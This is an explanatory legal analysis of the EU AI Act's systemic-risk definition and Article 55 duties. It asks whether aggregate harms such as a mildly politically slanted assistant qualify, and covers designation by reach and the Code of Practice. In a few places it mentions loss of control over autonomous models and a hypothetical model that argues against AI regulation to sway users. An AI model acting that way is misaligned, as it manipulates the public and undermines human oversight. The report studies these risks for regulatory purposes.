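# Societal-scale effects under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models

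## What does EU law ask of the companies behind the most capable AI models?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V, a shorter part, covers the models inside those products. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as an interface. For example, a chatbot on a phone is a system that contains a model, the trained program that composes its replies.

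Chapter V of the AI Act places its heaviest duties on the companies behind the most capable models. They must look for and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include negative effects on "the society as a whole".

### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model (below, a general-purpose model) as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked). The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a rough numerical test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point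 operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part).

The duties fall on the provider. This is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. The location of its headquarters makes no difference, although a provider from outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Some of these duties fall away for open-source models, unless the model carries systemic risk.)

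A smaller group of general-purpose models counts as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model usually enters this group by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument, and the model stays in the group if the Commission is not persuaded. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology changes.

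The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify by the first route. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include how widely businesses and the public use the model. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months. In July 2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the systemic-risk models. Their makers have since replaced all four with more capable models.

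### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) adds four duties for the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

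The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has no separate legal personality, and under Article 3(47) every mention of it in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the broadest and least specific of the four. It covers risks that may come from developing a model, placing it on the market, or using it, including everything customers do with it after release. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not specify how a provider should estimate either one or how much risk is too much. CSET fairly calls the Act "relatively vague" on this point.

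The duty to report serious incidents is hard to apply to slow damage to a society because of how the Act defines them. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These are mostly events that happen at a specific time. A gradual shift in what a population believes doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, except perhaps the breach of fundamental-rights obligations. If the Act obliges a provider to deal with such a shift, the obligation most likely comes from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

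### The Code of Practice

Because Article 55 is brief, Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that spell out what compliance involves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's 2 May deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with Article 55.

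Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter say that they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and that the Commission appointed them nine months before. The wider process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 56 allowed the AI Office to invite model providers to take part, so the companies had a chance to influence the rules by which the Commission would judge them.

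The safety chapter describes a cycle that a provider goes through before releasing or significantly updating a model. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, compares the results with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards until every risk is acceptable. Every provider must assess four specified risks and search for any others itself.

No company has to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company that refuses to sign still has the same four duties, but has to prove in another way that it has met them.

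How much a signature proves has caused some confusion. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators would assume a company which follows the Code also complies with the Act. The Act itself attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and does not mention it for codes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, settles the matter in its recital 41: codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The same recital bases the right to rely on a code partly on Article 54(2), which is about representatives. This is apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

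So a signatory, a provider that has signed the Code and uses it to show compliance, has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but no guarantee that the argument will succeed. Where the Code might require less than the Act, a company could follow the Code faithfully and still fall short of Article 55. This gap may be narrower in practice, because the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what it had called adequate.

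The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA. Fewer than 21 are applying the Safety and Security chapter, since the Commission says it is relevant only to a small number of providers. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only that chapter. It must prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way, but it has made the same commitments on systemic risk as Google and OpenAI.

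Meta declined to sign the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either, though providers can still join at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 55 applies in full to any of these companies that provides a systemic-risk model in the EU. CSET expects the Code to matter even to them, because it indicates the depth and rigour that the Commission will look for in whatever they submit instead.

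Companies have reasons to sign the code of practice beyond legal certainty. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration objected that the Commission was in effect forcing American companies to sign.

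### From duties to enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to reach the required standard. Models already on the market when the duties began have longer. Hill puts the start of enforcement for them in August 2027, two years after the duties began.

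The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

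Days before those powers took effect, the EU amended the Act. The amending law, usually known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It neither postponed nor softened the rules on general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and all the duties on providers of these models, keep their 2024 wording.

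The Omnibus did change some rules around those articles. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a step that CSET still expected in 2025. The AI Office gained exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so the same authority now generally supervises a company's chatbot and the model behind it. A new Article 4a also permits providers of AI models, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct certain biases. These data include people's political opinions, so the permission could be useful to a company that wanted to study political slant. But the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

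### Harm that no single answer causes

If a model helps one person build a biological weapon, the harm comes from a handful of answers to that person. A tester can make the same requests before the model is released and read the dangerous answers. The company can then filter out such requests or train the model to refuse them.

Suppose a model gives millions of voters slightly slanted answers. When people ask about two parties' tax plans, it tends to mention the cost of one plan a little earlier than the cost of the other. Nothing in the answers is false, and an editor who checked any one of them would let it pass. The company may not have intended the slant or even noticed it. If, hypothetically, ten million people consult the model before an election and the slant changes the vote of one in two hundred, it changes 50,000 votes. That is enough to decide a close election, and no investigator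 could trace the result to a particular conversation.

The second case is an aggregate effect, meaning an effect on a population that arises from many uses together, even though each use may be acceptable alone. Aggregate effects can occur outside elections too. Public debate could get worse if a great many people drew their arguments from the same few models, and a market could become less stable if a great many traders took the same advice.

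Lawyers' and policy researchers' descriptions of the Act do not settle whether it covers such effects. DLA Piper writes that systemic risk involves the "broader, cumulative impact" of general-purpose models on society, which would easily cover the slanted answers. But the word "cumulative" does not appear in the Act's definition. CSET's summary of the risks a signatory must look for beyond the four compulsory ones mentions public health, safety and fundamental rights, but not society.

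Must the provider of a systemic-risk model assess how the model's slanted answers affect an electorate, as a signatory must assess whether its model helps people build weapons? If so, could it do so, given that the evidence isn't in any single answer and is partly outside what the company can see?

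## Does the legal definition of systemic risk cover harm built up from many ordinary uses?

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act neither mentions aggregate effects nor rules them out. Its reference to "the society as a whole" is a good reason to include the political slant of a popular assistant. The main obstacle is that the opening phrase ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could give equally slanted answers.

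The definition matters even when nobody disputes a model's classification, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not cover harms outside the definition, however serious. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed Article 3 only in relation to safety components and company size, so the definition of systemic risk keeps its 2024 wording.

### How the definition fits together

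Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the model's developer, the firms that build on the model, and the people who use those firms' products. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition in much the same way.

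The definition's alternatives all fall within its condition about the market. A risk can affect the market because of the models' reach, or through negative effects, whether they have already happened or can reasonably be foreseen, on five protected interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Effects on any one of these five are enough, so a provider can't dismiss political slant on the ground that it injures nobody. But even when a model is widely used or harms society, the risk must still be shown to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

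The word "their" is also ambiguous. "A risk" is singular, so "their" must refer to either the models or their capabilities. If it refers to the models, the number of people and businesses using them can by itself produce the required impact. If it refers to the capabilities, "reach" more naturally means the range of things a capability can affect, and user numbers matter less. The first is the better reading, because the Act's preamble refers to "model reach" and the European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model could affect the market "due to its reach". The wording about reach doesn't mention negative effects, but some harm is still necessary because harm is part of the Act's definition of risk.

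Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU's market is a legal construction with fundamental rights built into it, so damage to those rights is damage to the market. They therefore reject a strictly commercial reading of "the Union market", under which a distorted election would count only if it disturbed trade. They admit that the wording isn't conclusive, since the definition still seems to require a separate effect on the market. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which refers simply to systemic risks "in the Union". Both laws rest on the EU's power to legislate for the internal market, so the difference in wording may matter little in practice. The AI Act's definition supports this view, because it treats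 harm to fundamental rights and to society as ways of affecting the market.

Palumbo also observes that the list of five protected interests, though it looks closed, may be open-ended in effect because the last interest is so broad.

The value-chain condition is the easiest for an aggregate effect to meet. Hacker and colleagues describe spread along the value chain as "vertical" diffusion from a model into the services built on it, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread of content among a platform's users. If a model has a political slant, products built on it can inherit the slant. The model maker's own chatbot is also part of the chain, since under Article 3(68) a company counts as a downstream provider even when its product uses its own model.

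### The broad reading

Under the broad reading, the political slant of a widely used assistant is a systemic risk even if a weaker model could cause the same harm.

The first argument that the definition covers such harm rests on the phrase "the society as a whole". If the phrase meant only a large number of injured individuals, it would add little to the other four interests. It adds more if it also protects things that people hold in common, such as a fair election. Hacker and colleagues similarly distinguish individual harms that merely add up from collective harms that exceed their sum, such as the decline of democratic discourse. In the example of the slanted tax answers, each voter loses very little, but the answers may change which government is elected.

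The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles and explain them, give the most explicit support for reading the definition to cover accumulated harm. Recital 110 lists "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" among the systemic risks, without requiring a malicious user or a particular incident. That item would cover slanted answers in which every statement is lawful and true, whereas the item on "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" would not. The recital adds that a model's fairness influences systemic risks, and that these risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", as harm built up from many ordinary uses does.

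Recital 111, which law firm Hannes Snellman's guide *CHAPTER V* presents alongside Article 51, supports the same conclusion. Under the recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market.

The Act's purpose also supports counting harm that builds up from many ordinary uses. EU courts interpret a provision in light of the law's aims, and one aim stated in Article 1 is a high level of protection for fundamental rights, including democracy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate that aim in their first paragraph.

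Supporters of the broad reading still have to explain the words "specific to". Their best answer is that the most advanced models must have the capability behind the risk, but other models can have it too. The ability to write fluent, plausible text on any political subject would then qualify, even though many ordinary models have it.

Article 51 gives this answer some support. As the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows, the Commission may designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the frontier models. Suppose that it designated a less capable model purely for its impact. The provider would then owe all four duties of Article 55, but on a strict understanding of "specific to" its model might have no systemic risks to assess. The legislators can hardly have wanted that. (Whether the Commission may designate a model for its wide use alone is a separate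 question.)

Researchers who worked with the definition before the Code existed tended to read it broadly. Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quoted both Article 3(65) and the recital's list when choosing search terms for their literature review. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave experts four categories of systemic risk taken from the Act, including negative effects on democratic processes, "such as civil discourse and electoral procedures", and harmful bias with risks to communities or societies. Both works show how informed readers understood the law at the time, but they are weak evidence that the article itself is that broad, because their examples come largely from the recital.

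### The narrow reading

In ordinary English, something is specific to a thing if it belongs only to that thing. A model doesn't need frontier capabilities to mention the cost of one party's tax plan before the cost of another's, and a small model trained on unbalanced text could do it just as well. If so, the harm comes from the assistant's popularity, which isn't a capability. The broad reading also means "specific to" excludes almost nothing, because the most advanced models can do nearly everything that weaker ones can.

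The recitals can't remove a condition from the definition. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and can't justify a departure from the provisions of the law itself. A recital may still help a court choose between two meanings that the words allow. On the narrow reading, recital 110 lists subjects in which systemic risks may arise, and each risk must still pass the test in Article 3(65). Recital 111 also gives the narrow reading some support, since it starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

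A comparison with the Digital Services Act supports both answers. Hacker and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act expressly requires the largest platforms to assess risks to civic discourse and electoral processes. The same legislators left those words out of Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which suggests that they may have wanted something different for AI models. Palumbo, however, points to recital 118 of the AI Act. When a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine, complying with the Digital Services Act creates a presumption that the AI Act's corresponding duties are met, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. This presumption makes sense only if the systemic risks in the two laws overlap, and risks to elections are an obvious candidate.

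The argument from proportionality is that the broad reading would give providers a duty without a clear limit, enforced by fines. People use a popular assistant to write school essays, choose medicines and draft complaints to landlords, and each of these uses could change society a little. Its provider would have to assess all of them, while a competitor whose weaker model did the same damage might have no such duty. On political questions, the Commission would also have to judge what a balanced answer looks like, which many people wouldn't want a public authority to do. Similar worries arose when experts were drafting the Code. According to Hacker and colleagues, a wider focus that included risks to fundamental rights would have created more uncertainty for providers and made their costs harder to calculate.

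These are good reasons for a limit, but the strictest version of the narrow reading excludes too much. Older models can also give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism. Hacker and colleagues point out that all three would be excluded if a risk counted as "specific" only when weaker models lacked it entirely. The legislators can't have meant to exclude biological weapons, which are one of the most prominent reasons for the rules.

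Under the strict version, some risks would also stop counting as systemic for no good reason. The European Commission states in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as high-impact will change as models improve. An assistant released two years ago may now be well behind the most advanced models, and its slant would then no longer count as a systemic risk, even if as many people used it as before. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

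Their wider complaint is that the "specific to" clause is a "conceptual error" because it confuses what makes a risk systemic with which companies should have to deal with it. Models well behind the frontier have already done serious harm, for example by producing fake nude images of real people. Legislators may have sound reasons to spare the makers of such models, but the paper argues that they should do so with an explicit threshold for computing power, capability or company size, rather than through the definition of risk. This criticism of the drafting is convincing, but it does little to support the broad reading because the paper accepts that the present text is restrictive.

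### Readings in between

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that current law requires a comparison of risk levels between models. A kind of risk may exist in many models and still be specific to the most advanced ones if it is significantly greater in them. This reading fits the Act's definition of risk, which is a matter of degree, and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities. It also gives a sensible result for weapons. If an older model gives an attacker a little help and a frontier model gives far more, the additional danger is specific to the frontier model. A risk that is about the same in both isn't systemic, even if it is high.

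This reading fits the text best because it gives the words "specific to" some effect without excluding the Act's own central examples. But for an aggregate effect, the result depends on what the comparison holds constant.

In the earlier hypothetical, a slant changes 50,000 votes among ten million users. Suppose an older model with the same slant and as many users would change only 10,000. The other 40,000 are due to the newer model's greater capability, perhaps because it argues better. Now suppose instead that the two models are equally persuasive, but only one million people use the older one. It would change 5,000 votes, and the difference of 45,000 is due entirely to the number of users. If the comparison between the models has to assume equal use, the slant is a systemic risk in the first situation but not in the second. If the comparison may take actual use into account, the slant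 can be a systemic risk in both.

Hacker and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. When they ask whether large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, they find mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased. Some studies find that certain explicit biases decrease, while another finds that implicit bias grows with model size in two model families. They still conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

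They are much more doubtful about hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Error rates tend to fall as models improve. One study they cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They see only "a narrow road" to including hallucinations, which is that an advanced model may present a falsehood more convincingly. But if wider use is a good enough link for discrimination, it should also be enough for hallucinations and political slant.

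Capability could make a slant more harmful in at least three ways. A more capable model may be more persuasive in each conversation. Its answers on other subjects may be right so often that users stop checking its answers about politics. Or its quality may be why so many people use it. Persuasiveness fits the words "specific to" most easily, because it is itself a capability and an experiment could measure whether a new model is more persuasive than an old one. Trust fits nearly as well, provided it comes from the model's performance and not from a familiar brand.

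The link through popularity is the weakest. People may use an assistant mainly because it is free or preinstalled on their phones, in which case its capabilities explain little of its reach. Even where quality attracts the users, a court might object that this argument makes every effect of a successful product "specific" to its capabilities, which would bring back the broad reading. The best reply is that the definition mentions reach, so it would be odd to count users when judging a risk's impact but ignore them when judging how large the risk is.

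On this intermediate reading, whether a slant is a systemic risk is partly a question of fact, and a provider may not know the answer before it investigates. Article 55 refers to "possible" systemic risks, so a provider with a plausible reason to think that its newest model moves opinion more than older ones did can't skip the assessment just because nobody has proved it. But a modest comparison with an older model might be enough to start with, because the European Commission writes in its guidelines that assessment and mitigation measures should be proportionate to the risks.

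### A biological weapon and a slanted assistant

The table applies each part of the definition to the report's two opening examples. For the first condition, it uses the comparison of risk levels.

| Part of the definition | Help with a biological weapon | Mild political slant in a popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if the model gives an attacker significantly more help than weaker models do | Yes, if greater capability makes the slant change more opinions; disputed if the only difference is the number of users |
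| Significant impact on the Union market through reach | Not needed, since one user may be enough | Probably, if "their reach" means the reach of the models |
| Significant impact on the Union market through negative effects | Yes, through public health, safety and public security | Yes, through society as a whole, if the slant is large enough and the market includes its democratic framework |
| Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Foreseeable, and tests before release can help to show how likely they are | The direction may be foreseeable, but the size is hard to estimate |
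| Able to spread at scale across the value chain | Less obvious, since the harm may come from a single conversation | Yes, since other products can inherit the slant |

The weapon fits the definition more clearly overall, but not on every point. One attacker with one set of answers doesn't look like something that spreads "at scale across the value chain". The weapon fits that phrase only if what spreads is the dangerous capability, which becomes available in each product built on the model unless someone blocks it. This is a reasonable but somewhat generous reading of the text.

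The argument for including weapons also gets its most explicit support from the recitals, because Article 3(65) doesn't mention weapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the definition to a biological model, cites recital 110's reference to lower barriers to weapons development. If the recitals are good evidence of what the legislators meant by a risk to public security, they are also good evidence of what the legislators meant by a risk to society. Supporters of the narrow reading who rely on recital 110 to include weapons therefore need to explain why its item on democratic processes deserves less weight.

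Harm is harder to establish for the slant than for the weapon. Everyone agrees that an epidemic is a harm, but a changed vote isn't obviously one, since newspapers, relatives and party leaflets change votes all the time. The provider or the Commission would have to explain how the assistant's influence is different. The most promising answer is that it is uniform, largely invisible to the voters, and comes from a source they take to be neutral.

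Geographic scale also matters because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level". A slant that affected a single mayoral election would almost certainly be too small, but one that affected several national elections or a European Parliament election could qualify.

### What the Commission and legal scholars make of it

The European Commission's examples of systemic risk have been moving away from cases like the slanted assistant. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers the Commission updated in spring 2025, describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples are chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. An earlier version had another example, "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale".

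The deletion has no legal effect, and both versions present their lists as examples only. But the deletion suggests that the Commission had come to see harms to public debate as less central to systemic risk, although the later version gives no reason for the change. Both versions also state that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, which counts against the narrow reading.

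The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more formal and somewhat stricter. In them, the Commission accepts that a provider can prove its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. A model's reach therefore can't substitute for capability when a provider contests its classification. This doesn't settle which harms count once a model has been classified.

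Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission paraphrases the definition more loosely, as risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The difference matters for aggregate effects because a risk specific to certain models, rather than to their capabilities, could arise from anything that sets those models apart, including how many people rely on them.

The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who objects to the definition's use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact" in one sentence. He argues that the repetition makes it unclear where a risk has to come from and how far its effects must extend. He fears that providers will exploit this, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. Under the present wording, a provider could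 reasonably make that argument about political slant.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that the Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing that uncertainty. Legislators didn't know what general-purpose models would do to society, so they wrote a flexible term and left companies to define much of it. A provider that doubts whether slant is a systemic risk therefore decides first, even though it has an interest in the answer.

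Carey also identifies a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for finished products. A general chatbot usually falls outside the listed high-risk uses, so if the provider's duty for the model doesn't cover the combined effect of the chatbot's answers, the high-risk rules probably won't either. This supports the broad reading, though the Digital Services Act fills part of the gap when a very large platform or search engine contains the model.

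Specialists in this area of law expect such disagreements to continue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces a scholarly commentary that sets out the best arguments for competing interpretations. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, writes that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary began in April 2026 with Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), so the first instalment didn't cover the definition of systemic risk, which is in Chapter I.

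No court judgment or formal European Commission decision appears to have settled whether Article 3(65) covers aggregate effects. Courts and the Commission have had little opportunity to do so, because enforcement began only in August 2026. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but it will base its own enforcement on its guidelines in the meantime. The question could reach the Court if a company challenged a fine or a national court referred it during another dispute.

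## Can wide use alone make a model a systemic risk?

Wide use can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules, but only if the Commission decides to designate it. No number of users triggers the rules automatically, and no designation on this ground appears to be public so far.

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which models are classified as posing systemic risk, while the definition in Article 3(65) determines which risks their providers must assess. Frontier assistants are classified this way because of their training compute, so their providers may have to assess political slant even if how widely a model is used plays no part in classification. The provider of a weaker but very popular model has no duties under Article 55 until the Commission designates the model, however strongly the model influences its users.

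### Designation for reach

When the Commission considers designating a model under Article 51(1)(b), it must take seven criteria into account. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists four of them: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training computation, and the types of input and output. A fifth covers measured abilities, including autonomy and access to tools. The last two, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern reach. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

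The presumption at 10,000 business users settles only one of seven criteria, whereas the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations settles the classification itself unless the provider can rebut it. Providers also do not have to report passing 10,000 business users. In a footnote to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises only two triggers for notification at present: the compute threshold, and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

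The wording of Article 51(1)(b) suggests that the European Commission could designate a model for its reach alone, since it refers to equivalent capabilities "or" an equivalent impact. In its questions and answers, the Commission explained that designation exists to capture models whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones, and elsewhere it describes systemic-risk models as the "most advanced or most impactful". The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information service on the Act, adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, so presumably reach can be too.

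In its guidelines, the Commission reserves the right to designate a model under Annex XIII even after accepting that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. That reservation would have little purpose if every designation required such capabilities.

On the other side, five of the seven criteria describe the model rather than its audience, and AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The phrase "an impact equivalent to" is also awkward, because the provision it refers to mentions capabilities but not impact. The recital suggests a workable comparison with the impact of models above the compute threshold. The Commission would then have to show that a popular model affects the Union about as much as those models do, and 10,000 business accounts would hardly prove that. The better view is that reach can be the main ground for a designation, but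 the Commission would need to examine the other criteria and give reasons beyond the presumption.

The timing of these duties also matters for slow effects on a population. The Article 55 duties apply as soon as a provider crosses the compute threshold, but if the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, they apply only from the day the provider learns of the decision. The model may therefore influence people for years before its first assessment. A provider that later requests a reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A large fall in the number of users would be an obvious example.

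### An unused power

The Commission has been able to designate models as posing systemic risk since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission describes its work up to August 2026 as receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but does not mention designation.

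The July 2025 guidelines give a provider little help in predicting whether its model will be designated. They refer to Annex XIII for the criteria and explain the procedure, but they contain no method for counting users. For example, it is unclear whether a business that registers but never uses the model counts towards the 10,000, although the words "made available" suggest that it does.

The Digital Services Act already places additional duties on services with very large numbers of users. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, after its operator declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The operator has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to electoral processes.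 But the designation applies to the service, so if a model had the same number of users spread over hundreds of smaller products, none of those products might come near 45 million.

### Models that the present rules miss

A model can stay below the compute threshold and still be good enough to attract many users. A company can build such a model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the small model's provider need not count the computation used to train the large one, but it must count the computation it uses to generate training examples that it keeps private. It could then serve millions of people with a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train and gives answers similar to a frontier model's. It is uncertain whether the small model would avoid the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission also treats everything a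 provider does after the main training run as development of the same model.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* examines a protein-design model that falls outside the rules for two reasons. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 fills in the rest. The paper argues that this could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon, but concedes that these judgements are subjective and not based on empirical measurement.

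ESM3's training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could in principle designate it as a systemic-risk model anyway, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. But only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and the Commission's working test for general purpose is 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 meets the compute criterion but works with proteins, not human language. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

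That conclusion is slightly too firm, because the guidelines allow that a model that fails the working test may, exceptionally, still be general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The paper's preferred short-term remedy depends on such flexibility. The Commission would read "generality" broadly enough to include many tasks within biology, designate ESM3, and then revise its guidelines to match. The alternatives are to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate models that are not general-purpose, or to rely on other laws such as export controls.

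ESM3 is nearly the opposite of a popular assistant, since its danger lies in what a few users might do with it. A popular assistant generates language, so it easily counts as general-purpose. Still, neither would face the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission chose to act. A widely used model can also fall outside the rules entirely if it isn't general enough. The guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which would stay outside the rules even if every phone in Europe used it.

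### The argument for counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for taking reach seriously. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published it as one of six studies by outside experts. The views in it are those of its four authors and, according to a disclaimer, not necessarily those of the Commission.

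One concern about wide use is that an assistant shapes what its users read and how they see a subject, and that the small changes in their beliefs add up. On this view, the risks of wide use come mostly from bias, meaning a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way.

They give four examples, none of which requires a frontier model or a malicious user. A politically biased model might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject came up and sway some of its users. A model with gender or racial bias might reinforce stereotypes in the stories it helps people write, an area that the Act's high-risk rules don't cover. A model that leaned towards American customs could make European culture more uniform and serve less-represented groups worse. And a model that misinformed people about climate change could leave many of them with the same misconception.

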